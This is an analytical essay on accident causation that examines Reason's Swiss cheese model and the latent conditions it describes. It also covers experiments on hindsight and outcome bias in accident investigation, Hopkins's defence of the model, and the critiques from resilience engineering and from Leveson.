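The 2006 concession is in some tension with the test that Reason set in 1990, which his idea would fail if sites with bad scores had no more accidents than the rest. The two are consistent if the concession covers only the drawing of slices and holes, and the test covers the claim that weaknesses raise the risk. A manager who has seen only the drawing may not notice the difference, and may take the drawing's popularity as a sign that the claim has passed its test.

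In *The Human Contribution* (2008), Reason distinguished conditions from causes and described what he called the counterfactual fallacy. An investigator commits this fallacy by going from "the accident would not have happened if the managers had acted differently" to "the managers' conduct caused the accident". A building cannot burn without oxygen, but every building that is not on fire also contains oxygen, so no fire investigator would report oxygen as the cause.

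The but-for test is too easy to pass. Hopkins, who defends Reason, accepts that any accident has an infinite set of but-for causes, including the injured worker's presence at work that day. He would keep only those that someone can control. This makes the list shorter and more practical, but a weakness that managers can control may still be present at 80 per cent of sites.

### The model as a shared picture

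Larouzee and Le Coze accept that the model cannot be refuted and defend it on other grounds. They regard it as a boundary object, a sociological term for something that people from different professions can interpret differently and still use to work together. An engineer, a nurse and a regulator can look at the same drawing and discuss where their defences are weak. On this view, the model has succeeded because it turned attention from the last person to touch the controls to the whole organization, including senior managers. Reason argued similarly in 2008 that the truth about accidents is mostly unknowable and in any case matters less than practical utility.

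Evidence that people understand the drawing in the same way is mixed. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey in which Thomas Perneger (2005) showed it, without any text, to health professionals who used the model regularly and said they were comfortable with it. Most correctly took a slice to be a barrier and a hole to be a failure. Only about half recognized the arrow as a path to an accident, and 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Few understood that a hole could stand for both a latent condition and an unsafe act. Perneger warned that people were using the same label without realizing that they meant different things by it.

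Larouzee and Le Coze reply that some variation in interpretation is to be expected, and that the interesting question is how the drawing helps despite it. This assumes that the drawing does help, which a survey of how people read a diagram cannot establish.

They also discuss the critics' motives, arguing that researchers make their names by overturning established models and consultants sell replacements. This may be true, but Reason had a commercial interest too. In the early 1990s, he and Wreathall founded a consulting company whose clients included British Airways and British Petroleum, and Reason worked for it part-time until 2012. These interests don't affect whether the arithmetic about the thousand factories is correct.

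Defending the model as a shared picture answers the complaint that it is unscientific, but not the objection that every organization is full of latent conditions. A picture can help people talk about weaknesses without helping them judge which ones matter. Reason's statement in 2000 that people can identify and remedy latent conditions before an adverse event went well beyond offering a picture, and it needs other support.

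### Counting weaknesses instead of spotting them

A better reply is that the objection concerns only whether weaknesses are present. To return to Reason's comparison, every patient has a blood pressure, but only a high reading is a warning. Similarly, the number or severity of weaknesses might separate dangerous sites from safe ones even if every site has some.

Knowing that every factory has latent conditions doesn't help identify which factories are at greater risk, but knowing how many each one has can help. Suppose an inspector checks each of the 1,000 factories for 20 weaknesses and finds at least five everywhere. If 50 factories have 15 or more, and 4 of the 10 accidents happen at those 50, their risk is 8 per cent, compared with about 0.6 per cent for the other 950.

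The arithmetic of combinations makes a particular accident hard to forecast, but it also supports this reply. If a site cut its weaknesses from 100 to 50, it would eliminate 88 per cent of the possible sets of three, though the dangerous sets might be among those that remained.

The severity of latent conditions could matter as much as their number. A crew one person short on a quiet route and a crew four people short on a busy one both count as undermanned, and an inspector who only ticks a box will miss the difference. A severity scale would show the difference, but the inspector has to set the scale before any accident, because people who know that a ship has capsized may rate its undermanning as worse.

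Reason observed that investigators find more latent conditions the more deeply they investigate, so a long list may only mean that the investigation was thorough. If inspectors spend six months at a factory after an explosion and an afternoon at its neighbour, the first will have the longer list whatever its real condition. To compare sites fairly, inspectors need to ask the same questions and put in the same effort at each one. The Tripod Delta questionnaire at least makes this possible.

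Patrick Hudson, who had worked on Tripod, later offered a simple way to add weaknesses together, the "Rule of Three", which Hudson (2014) traces to studies for Shell Aircraft in 1992. The rule uses the colours of a traffic light, and any three oranges can add up to a red, so three middling problems can together be a reason to stop the work even if none is bad enough alone. This fits Reason's theory well and is easy to apply before anything has gone wrong. Learning how well it works would require counting how often three oranges come up before flights that land safely.

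## How knowing the outcome changes the judgment of investigators

An inspector who rates a ferry's undermanning after the ferry has capsized knows an outcome that nobody knew when it left port. Nearly all accident investigators are in this position. Psychologists have studied the effects of knowing the outcome since the 1970s, usually by giving several groups of people the same facts with different endings or no ending. They have found that knowing the ending produces hindsight bias and outcome bias, and changes which facts people consider relevant.

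### The same facts with different endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiment that started this research. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage was about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids, but they had only about 12,000 men. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

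One group estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes without learning the result. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. The sentence was false for three of these groups.

Students who did not know the result gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In all of them, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of the students who had read an outcome called it certain.

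The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. This difference matters more for latent conditions than the shift in probabilities does, because investigators judge relevance when they list contributing factors. For example, they could judge the same understaffed night shift much more relevant after a fire than after a theft.

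In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as if they did not know it. They overestimated what they would have known. In a third, students overestimated what other people had known without being told the outcome. So an investigator may sincerely try to set the accident aside and still overestimate how clearly the managers saw the danger.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of people who know the outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference.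 Their pooled estimate was 0.12 standard deviations, which would lower the 73 per cent to about 55 per cent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, which also examined symptoms of depression and may be the same Brazilian study.

Hindsight bias can also work in the opposite direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they had learned it, but their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened. It is therefore wrong to assume that every investigator exaggerates how foreseeable an accident was, or to correct every report by the same amount.

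### Judging the decision by the result

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. Some cases differed only in whether the treatment had worked, and the students rated the decisions higher when they turned out well. The sample was very small, and each student saw several versions, so some remembered an earlier rating and repeated it.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a larger version in which each of 692 participants saw one case with one ending. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. In one version he decides to go ahead, and in another his physician decides.

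If the five extra years apply to patients who survive the operation, the operation is worth the risk even without counting the relief from pain. A 92 per cent chance of living 15 more years gives an average of 13.8 years, compared with 10 years without surgery.

Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients. The average stayed above zero even after a failure, so on the whole participants still thought the decision was right, but with much less conviction.

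Most participants thought the outcome should count. The 44 who said it should not still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The group is small, but the result suggests that people who disapprove of outcome bias can still show it.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient, temporarily in some and permanently in others. For each case they wrote a second version, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate.

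When Caplan and his colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. It rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. The reviewers were judging work they did themselves every week, and the severity of the injury was weak evidence of whether a colleague had been careful.

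### A drawbridge in Duluth

None of these experiments involves a dormant weakness in a system. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) comes much closer to testing whether a latent condition looks as obvious before an accident as it does afterwards.

They invented a case in which the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge. An operator works there day and night during the shipping season. In winter the river usually freezes and no boats use it, so the city has to decide whether to pay someone to watch the bridge. Ice or debris could jam under the lowered bridge, dam the river and flood the land upstream. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. In the terms used earlier, the unattended bridge is a latent condition, and a sudden thaw or a loose barge is a possible trigger.

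Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each watched slides and listened to actors for about half an hour. Twenty-five heard a planning meeting at which the city had not yet decided whether to hire a bridge operator. The other 51 heard a trial. In this version, the city had decided not to hire one, and in March of the bridge's first winter a barge and blocks of ice lodged under it. The river flooded a bakery, and the owner sued.

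The witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A city engineer produced a memo that listed flooding among the bridge's hazards and advised the city to consider a winter operator, but his chairman called him overzealous. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector remembered four or five cases in 40 years but could not say when they happened.

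An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. The students therefore had to support hiring an operator if they thought the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. This rule is a version of a test American courts use for negligence, in which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. At the trial, the judge told the students to estimate the probability from what the city knew when it made its decision.

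| What the students heard | Students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting before any flood | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 26 | 15 (58%) |
| Trial after the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 14 (56%) |

The combined figure for the two trial groups was 57 per cent, more than twice the figure for the planning meeting. With so few students, the size of this gap is uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 11 to 54 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The trial groups also gave a higher estimate of the yearly chance of a flood.

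The engineer had already identified this latent condition in a memorandum. All the students read the memorandum, and those who knew about the flood took it more seriously. The difficulty was deciding whether the hazard ranked high enough to justify spending $100,000 a year.

The planning group may have been right. According to the testimony, the water became dangerous about one year in 12, and a boat came loose perhaps one year in nine. If a flood required both, and the two were unrelated, it would happen about once a century. The real risk would be higher, because high water can tear boats loose and ice could block the river without a boat. Still, the testimony gives little reason to put the chance above 10 per cent.

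Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that the group judging without knowledge of the flood could be the one in error, because people may underestimate the risk of something that has not happened yet. They called this a possible "foresight bias". The experiment shows that the two groups disagreed, but it cannot show which was more accurate, because an imaginary bridge has no true rate of flooding. Someone who shares Reason's view could argue that learning of the flood helped the trial group see a risk that the other group missed.

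Among students who favoured an operator, the average estimate was 15.9 per cent at the planning meeting and 17.8 per cent at the trial. Among those who did not, it was 7.0 and 6.5 per cent. Knowing about the flood led more students to give estimates above 10 per cent, but barely changed the average on either side of that threshold. This complicates the result, because some students may have decided whether to favour an operator first and then picked an estimate to match.

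The setting could account for part of the gap between the two groups, because a trial invites people to assign blame and a planning meeting does not. One reply from Kamin and Rachlinski was that both groups had to base their decisions on probability, but this would not have restrained the students much if they chose the probability after deciding. The students also judged alone, without the discussion a jury would have, and heard nothing about who carried the burden of proof.

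In one respect, the experiment made foresight easier than it usually is. The planning group spent half an hour on a single hazard, with witnesses on both sides. A real city council would have considered the bridge as one item on a long agenda, and a safety manager with forty findings might have given it a few minutes.

### How investigators assemble a story

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, argued that investigators go through the record of an accident, collect remarks and actions that seem to show the same thing, and join them into a theme, although the people involved never saw them together.

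One of his examples is an airliner that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official investigators blamed some of the crew's errors on haste. The flight had left Miami almost two hours late. During the descent the captain asked the first officer to keep the speed up, and about ten minutes later the first officer said they would have to "scramble to get down" to a different runway.

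Dekker objected that the investigators had based their evidence of haste on remarks spread over more than half an hour of flying and left out what happened in between. Each remark had its own reasons at the time. He compared the record to a quarry from which an investigator takes stones for a building. Once investigators have settled on "hurry" as the theme, they search for more evidence of it.

Dekker's warning about method is fair, but he did not rule out that the crew were in a hurry. Pilots who are running late and talk about scrambling may well be in a hurry. As with the thousand factories, a better check would be to compare the crew's recording with recordings from late flights that landed safely.

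His distinction between available and observable data is more useful for judging latent conditions. After the crash, the manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that they were turning left. The information was available in the cockpit, but the pilots had other tasks and may not have been looking at it. Similarly, investigators may find evidence of a weakness in an old maintenance file. This proves that the information existed, but not that anyone had a reason to open the file or would have noticed the evidence.

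Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace the causes. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*, Dekker pointed out that the evidence does not determine where they should stop. He discussed the ValuJet crash near Miami, in which oxygen generators caught fire in the hold. Prosecutors charged employees of the maintenance contractor, who had not fitted the generators with safety caps, but the contractor had no caps to give them. Investigators who stop at the mechanics will recommend discipline rather than go a step further and ask about supplies.

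The safety researchers Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel call a related problem "what you look for is what you find". Investigators' assumptions about what causes accidents, including those built into their manuals, influence what they find. Investigators who hunt for "latent offenders" will find them, just as those with a form for operator errors will record operator errors. After Chernobyl, international experts at first put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design, though by then they also had more information about it.

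Investigators would still find mostly what their form covered even if they did not know whether a site had had an accident. Hiding the outcome would therefore not correct this problem, which is different from hindsight bias.

After a serious incident, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into how and why it happened. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) objected to the name because it suggests that an incident has only one or a few root causes. British teams have 60 days to finish and American teams have 45. The investigators are usually local staff rather than specialists, so they may have to criticize colleagues and managers they will go on working with. Peerally and colleagues thought hindsight bias skewed these inquiries, and that teams sometimes stopped at a cause that suited everyone and left out causes the hospital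 could not easily fix.

Investigators also tend to settle for weak remedies, such as reminders to staff, when the problem is badly designed equipment or systems. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45 to 70 per cent. Peerally and colleagues did not measure how much hindsight contributes to these problems, and deadlines and office politics could explain much of them.

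### Reducing the bias

Most simple remedies for hindsight bias have failed. In the earlier experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed, it didn't help to urge people to try harder, reward them for unbiased answers or warn them about the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski's own warning also failed (see the last row of the table), although the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways the events could have turned out.

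Making people produce the alternatives themselves has worked better. In the successful studies, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened or list facts that supported other outcomes. The students in the Duluth experiment only had to listen, and some may not have followed the instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested a verdict form that would require jurors to write out alternatives, but did not test one. Even the better methods only reduced the bias. Fischhoff (2025) similarly concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that warnings have little effect, but that changing how people think through past events might help.

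In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 59 per cent. When the researchers then asked the same people to judge as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49 per cent, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Perhaps people can correct for the bias when they answer both questions and see that the answers ought to differ. An accident inquiry could easily copy this by asking its members for two estimates, one using everything they know now and one using only what was on file the day before the accident.

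Dekker proposed a more laborious method for investigators. They first set out the events in order, in the language of the people doing the work, and divide them into episodes. For each episode, they reconstruct what information was available, then work out what the people were trying to do and what they would have noticed. They introduce general psychological terms only after these steps, and document their reasoning so that others can check it. This order is sensible because investigators establish the facts before choosing a theme. Dekker did not test whether the method makes investigators less biased, and they would still know that the aircraft had crashed.

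Hiding the outcome, where possible, is the surest way to keep it from influencing judgment. Some legal scholars have suggested splitting trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski doubted that this would work, because jurors can infer from the lawsuit that an accident occurred.

A regulator could limit the effect of hindsight by giving reviewers files on twenty factories, each describing the site on a particular day, and telling them only that some of the factories later had accidents. Reviewers who could not guess which ones would have to judge the weaknesses from the evidence in the files. But a clerk who knew about an explosion when compiling a file might include more about the valves, so the safest files are those that inspectors wrote before any accident.

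### Hopkins's defence of hindsight

Hopkins, unlike critics such as Dekker, thinks hindsight helps investigators prevent the next accident. He calls it "a virtue, not a vice" for this purpose because it lets them see things that the people involved could not, understand why those people acted as they did, and work out what training or incentives would change their behaviour. He accepts that hindsight distorts blame, above all when a court has to decide whether someone was negligent.

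The Duluth case can show why this is partly right. Suppose the city did not know whether its bridge was safe, with a 2 per cent chance of flooding each year, or dangerous, with a 20 per cent chance. It had good reason to think the odds were four to one in favour of safe. The overall chance of a flood was then 5.6 per cent, which is below the threshold for hiring an operator, so the city was right not to hire one. After a flood in the first winter, the chance that the bridge is dangerous rises from 20 to 71 per cent. The chance of a flood next year rises to 14.9 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the city should now hire an operator.

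It is not biased to conclude both that the city was not negligent and that it should change its policy, provided that nobody uses the 14.9 per cent to judge the original decision. Fischhoff made the same allowance in 1975, when he noted that someone who had seen several similar wars could properly learn from the result of another. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an outcome can be real evidence of how likely it was, but that courts have no consistent way of handling such evidence.

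How much investigators can learn from an outcome depends on how uncertain the risk was beforehand. In the bypass case, doctors already knew, presumably from many earlier operations, that 8 per cent of patients died, so one more death should hardly change anyone's mind. Participants nevertheless rated the decision more than a point lower after the operation failed. If a hospital trying to prevent harm reacted the same way and stopped offering the operation, its patients would lose years of life. Outcome bias can therefore distort decisions about what to change even when nobody is trying to assign blame.

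According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, Frederick Cheney, one of the anaesthetists who tested their colleagues' judgment, was concerned that if the severity of an injury shifted reviewers' judgments, it could also shift their advice on prevention. He explained that American anaesthetists had been studying old malpractice claims since 1985, and that they relied on reviewers to identify causes and develop ways of reducing risk, as well as to say whether the care had been poor.

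Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital inquiry that failed to prevent a repeat of the error it investigated. During a routine cataract operation, the surgical team implanted the wrong lens. An assistant had brought that lens into the room, and the surgeon had brought another. The investigators blamed the presence of a second lens and a failure to double-check. The hospital responded with training, better paperwork, a poster, and a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

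The protocol addressed the specific error in the first accident, in which the assistant had brought the wrong lens, but did little about the general problem of lenses that people can mix up. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the inquiry might have failed for other reasons. Even so, the investigators had an accurate account, in hindsight, of one way the error could happen, and they chose a remedy that still allowed it to happen another way.

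Investigators also learn from an accident about only one of the hazards they have to compare. The engineer in Duluth warned in a memorandum of car accidents and boat collisions as well as floods. After the flood, the city knows more about floods but has learned nothing new about car accidents. It may be right to spend $100,000 a year on an operator, but the same money might prevent more harm if spent on better road barriers. Peerally and colleagues recommend analysing many incidents together so that a hospital does not commit its money to preventing one very rare event just because it was the latest.

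## The reply that prevention does not require prediction

A ferry company that hires enough crew may prevent a capsizing without knowing on which crossing it would have happened. Hopkins uses this point to defend the Swiss cheese model against critics who object that nobody can use it to predict the future. Resilience engineering researchers also give up forecasting particular accidents, but they would rather help people cope with surprises than list the holes in the defences.

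### Sufficient causes and but-for causes

Hopkins separates two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause inevitably produces its effect if nothing else changes in the meantime. Tipping the first domino in a row is sufficient to bring down the last, so an onlooker can predict the result. A but-for cause may be far from sufficient, as the Herald's earlier safe crossings with too few crew suggest.

Predicting an accident with confidence requires knowing a sufficient cause. In most workplaces nobody can list all the relevant factors, let alone stop them changing. Hopkins argues that safety work can do without this knowledge. Investigators find out what change would have stopped the last accident, and managers then make it.

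Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written that Reason reinvented the domino model of accidents, which H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Hopkins replies that in Reason's model a failed barrier does not knock over the next one, which normally holds and stops the accident.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a hazard has to get past three independent barriers that each fail one time in a hundred. All three will fail together one time in a million. If one barrier is missing, the figure rises to one in 10,000, and if two are missing, to one in a hundred. Hopkins thinks major accidents happen because barriers that should be in place are missing, not because of a one-in-a-million coincidence. This helps Reason's case, because an inspector can check for missing barriers before an accident.

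Hopkins admits that barriers are often not fully independent, and that sometimes the failure of one causes the rest to fail. Dominoes are a fair comparison for those systems, and anyone who multiplies the three probabilities will badly underestimate the danger.

Hopkins also criticises Dekker's *Safety Differently* (2015), which treats the Swiss cheese model as a product of Newton's physics. In a Newtonian world, someone who knew everything about the present could work out what happened before and what will happen next, but nobody knows that much about a workplace. Hopkins quotes Dekker as concluding that analysing past accidents is of doubtful use, because the past does not entirely determine the future.

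Hopkins accepts that people cannot predict the future in this way, but argues that looking back is still useful. An investigator would need almost complete knowledge to establish a sufficient cause, but can establish a but-for cause just by showing that the accident would not have happened without it. Hopkins is right about this. A family whose house burned because it had no smoke alarm can sensibly buy one for the next house without knowing whether that house will ever catch fire.

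### Why some prediction returns

However, Hopkins also writes that recommendations based on but-for causes "could be expected to reduce the likelihood of similar accidents". This prediction does not follow from the facts of one accident. The eye hospital's new protocol, for example, did not prevent a second wrong lens. A repair reduces future accidents only if the weakness it removes would have contributed to some of them.

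Ranking weaknesses is also difficult. If each of five weaknesses was necessary for an accident, repairing any one of them would have prevented it, so the but-for test ranks them equally. Hopkins's rule of keeping only the causes that someone can control does not separate them either. The Herald's managers could have hired more crew or loosened the timetable, but they could also have sold the ship or closed the Zeebrugge route, and either would have prevented the accident more certainly than an extra deckhand.

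Managers choosing between repairs have to estimate how many accidents each would prevent and what it would cost. Suppose two repairs each cost £100,000 a year, and either would have prevented the company's last accident. If the first fixes a weakness that would contribute to half of the company's future accidents, and the second fixes one that would contribute to one in fifty, the first will prevent 25 times as many. Even a good inquiry into the last accident cannot show which weakness would contribute to more future accidents.

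In a footnote, Hopkins mentions a third meaning of "cause" that fits this problem better. Smoking is a statistical cause of lung cancer because it raises the chance of the disease, although many smokers never get it. He notes that statistical causes let us predict how likely something is, but not whether it will definitely happen. A manager with forty findings needs this kind of prediction. In his main argument, Hopkins contrasts predicting an accident with preventing one, and so leaves out the option in between, which is to estimate how much each weakness raises the risk.

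People can sometimes prevent accidents with very little estimation. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, describes the danger that hospital staff will connect a tube carrying medicine, oxygen or liquid food to the wrong line. If designers give each kind of tube a connector that fits only its own kind, staff cannot make that mistake, and the designers do not have to predict when someone would have made it. But she points out that universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient. A hospital deciding whether to pay for the safer ones still has to estimate roughly how much harm they would prevent.

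Hopkins therefore has a good answer to anyone who demands that Reason's followers predict particular accidents, but he has no answer to the ranking problem in the example of the thousand factories.

### Whether the next accident will resemble the last

Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Dekker are among the best-known advocates of resilience engineering, which aims to keep systems safe when something unexpected happens. They doubt that even an accurate list of the weaknesses behind past accidents will describe the next accident.

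Hollnagel (2010) classed the Swiss cheese model as a complex but linear account of cause and effect, in which active failures combine with latent conditions and the remedy is to strengthen the barriers. In the glossary of *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel (2017) describes a "causality credo" that he thinks underlies such models. People who hold it believe that something must have gone wrong before any bad outcome, and that with enough evidence they can find the causes and remove or neutralize them.

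Hollnagel argues that using past causes to prevent future accidents assumes a symmetry between past and future, in which accidents keep happening for the same reasons. An investigator might find that untrained staff contributed to an explosion and recommend better training. The training will help prevent another explosion of that kind, but not one caused by a new control system that misleads even the best operators.

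How strong this objection is depends on how much has to stay the same. Reason never expected the same unsafe acts to recur, so he wanted companies to repair types instead of tokens. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, he praised organizations that do not treat the past as an infallible guide and keep looking for new ways in which weaknesses might combine. His theory needs symmetry only between types, meaning that poor training and bad procedures must keep causing trouble, even if in new forms. That assumption is reasonable for a ferry route that has hardly changed in twenty years but much riskier for a two-year-old technology.

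Hollnagel bases his own proposal on the idea that many systems are "intractable", meaning that they change before anyone can finish describing them. He gives emergency management after a natural disaster as an example, and contrasts it with an assembly line. Nobody can write instructions for every situation in an intractable system, so the people in it have to keep adjusting their work to the circumstances. These adjustments nearly always succeed. Hollnagel thinks accidents come from the same adjustments, so he wants managers to study how work usually goes right and help it go right. He calls this approach Safety-II, and the search for faults and failures Safety-I.

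Hollnagel still relies on some prediction. In a passage that Leveson (2020) quotes in *Safety III*, he writes that managers who want to act before events need "to foresee what can happen with acceptable certainty", and suggests that they look for patterns across events. Leveson answers that people who look only for patterns in past events assume that the world will not change. By this argument, Hollnagel's objection to the Swiss cheese model also applies to his own advice.

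Some foresight is hard to avoid, because preparations for one kind of surprise may not help with another. A hospital that keeps spare nurses on call can adapt to a sudden rush of patients, but the nurses will be little help if the pharmacy sends up a contaminated drug. Because managers have limited money for spare capacity, just as they do for repairs, they have to judge which surprises are worth preparing for.

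### Reason on people as a safeguard

By 2008 Reason agreed with much of this. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* he wrote that timely adjustment by people "preserves imperfect systems in an uncertain and dynamic world". Managers who try to hold staff to approved behaviour may therefore weaken their most important safeguard. He thought greater resilience was achievable but a system with no defects was not.

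One of his examples comes from Jane Carthey's observations of heart surgery on newborn babies. A surgeon left a swab inside a baby's chest. The scrub nurse told the team several times that her count was one short, but the surgeon ignored her. About ten minutes later she announced that she would pass no more instruments. This forced the surgeon to stop and look, and he found the swab pressing on a coronary artery in time to avoid a crisis. Nobody had predicted that this surgeon would forget this swab. But the nurse still relied on a defence designed in advance, because without the routine of counting swabs she would have had no grounds for insisting that one was missing.

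Reason also wanted to teach junior staff to recognize dangerous situations. They would rate their own condition, the surroundings and the task from one to three each, and a total of six or more should make them wary. He developed the idea after studying a case in which two junior doctors injected a cancer drug meant for a vein into the spine of an 18-year-old, who died about three weeks later. The doctor supervising the injection had been in his post for three days and was not supposed to do clinical work for two weeks. No senior doctor was nearby, and the patient had arrived unannounced.

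In effect, Reason was asking junior doctors to find latent conditions on the spot, minutes before they could do harm, and to add them up. He said a high score would mean only that an error was more likely. Like Hudson's Rule of Three, the score is less useful the more often it signals danger when nothing goes wrong. If junior doctors score six or more every day, they will soon learn to proceed anyway.

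Reason saw a serious drawback in relying on people to adapt. He cited a study by Tucker and Edmondson, who watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with problems such as broken equipment and missing supplies. On 93 per cent of occasions the nurses found a short-term fix and went on caring for their patients, leaving the underlying problem in place. On 42 per cent of occasions they asked another nurse for help instead of someone senior enough to solve the problem.

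Good adaptation can make latent conditions harder to find. If a nurse borrows a pump from the next ward every morning, her patients stay safe, but her manager never learns that the ward is short of pumps. Reason warned that the hospital may discover such conditions only after a bad event. An organization that follows the resilience engineers' advice needs some way for staff to report what they had to work around, or it will know less about its weaknesses than before.

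### Leveson's objections and her alternative

Leveson edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but she has since become a harsh critic of Hollnagel's version. Her best objection is that people can adapt only if someone has designed the system to let them. She argues that operators need timely information that something is wrong and some means of acting on it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement. Without power, they lost the instruments for monitoring the reactors and the means to control them.

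She also thinks people learn little from success. When staff skip a step to save time and nothing happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe, though they may only have been lucky. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. She is similarly suspicious of high reliability organizations, the model that Reason had admired. Some companies that followed the model's principles "religiously", she writes, had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and she cites the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Anyone assessing the theory needs to look at these failures, although we cannot tell from a few disasters whether the principles help on average.

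Leveson goes too far when she says that she cannot imagine why investigators would study how things usually go right. One of her own cases shows why they should. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient suffered harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and this had never mattered. But this operation was of a new kind that required the drug, and nobody had told her. An investigator who knew nothing about ordinary practice would probably have recorded a careless omission. Leveson's investigators understood the omission because they found out what the nurse normally did.

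In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposed an alternative to resilience engineering, in which engineers write down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and someone keeps checking whether they are still true. The designers of TCAS, a device that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions, assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile in the 20 years after 1990. Anyone can check this assumption by counting aircraft. If traffic exceeds that figure, engineers have to redo the calculations, even if no aircraft have come close to colliding.

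This closely resembles the pathogen audits that Reason suggested in 1988, although Leveson has a low opinion of his model. It also avoids much of the trouble with hindsight, because the designers state before any accident what would count as a weakness.

Ranking the assumptions remains a problem. Leveson accepts that nobody can check an unlimited number of them, and would give priority to those whose failure would do the most damage. She has some reason to distrust estimates of likelihood. Boeing assumed that a certain battery failure on its 787 would happen once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. She would instead ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime.

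She concedes that plausibility could reasonably be seen as a stand-in for likelihood, and her own example supports this. She would leave out a meteorite striking an aircraft, which is possible but has never happened, and she can do so only because she judges it extremely unlikely. Her method therefore still needs predictions, though they are much cruder, and probably more honest, than a calculation to seven decimal places.

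### What would count against each position

An investigator can refute one of Hopkins's but-for causes by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. Testing his advice would take more work, because researchers would have to compare companies that carried out the recommendations of accident inquiries with similar companies that did not. If both groups went on to have the same number of accidents of the kind investigated, knowing what would have stopped the last accident would help little in preventing the next, and Hopkins's defence of the Swiss cheese model would fail by its own standard.

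Resilience engineers' position would be impossible to refute if they called a hospital resilient whenever it recovered from a surprise and not resilient enough whenever it didn't. In 2006, Reason accepted the same criticism of his drawing of slices and holes. To avoid it, resilience engineers would have to measure the capacity to adapt beforehand, perhaps by giving teams unannounced problems in drills. If the teams that coped best later harmed as many patients as the rest, that would be evidence against the position. Hollnagel's point about symmetry can be checked separately. If most serious accidents involve types of weakness already familiar from earlier ones, the past is a better guide than he allows.

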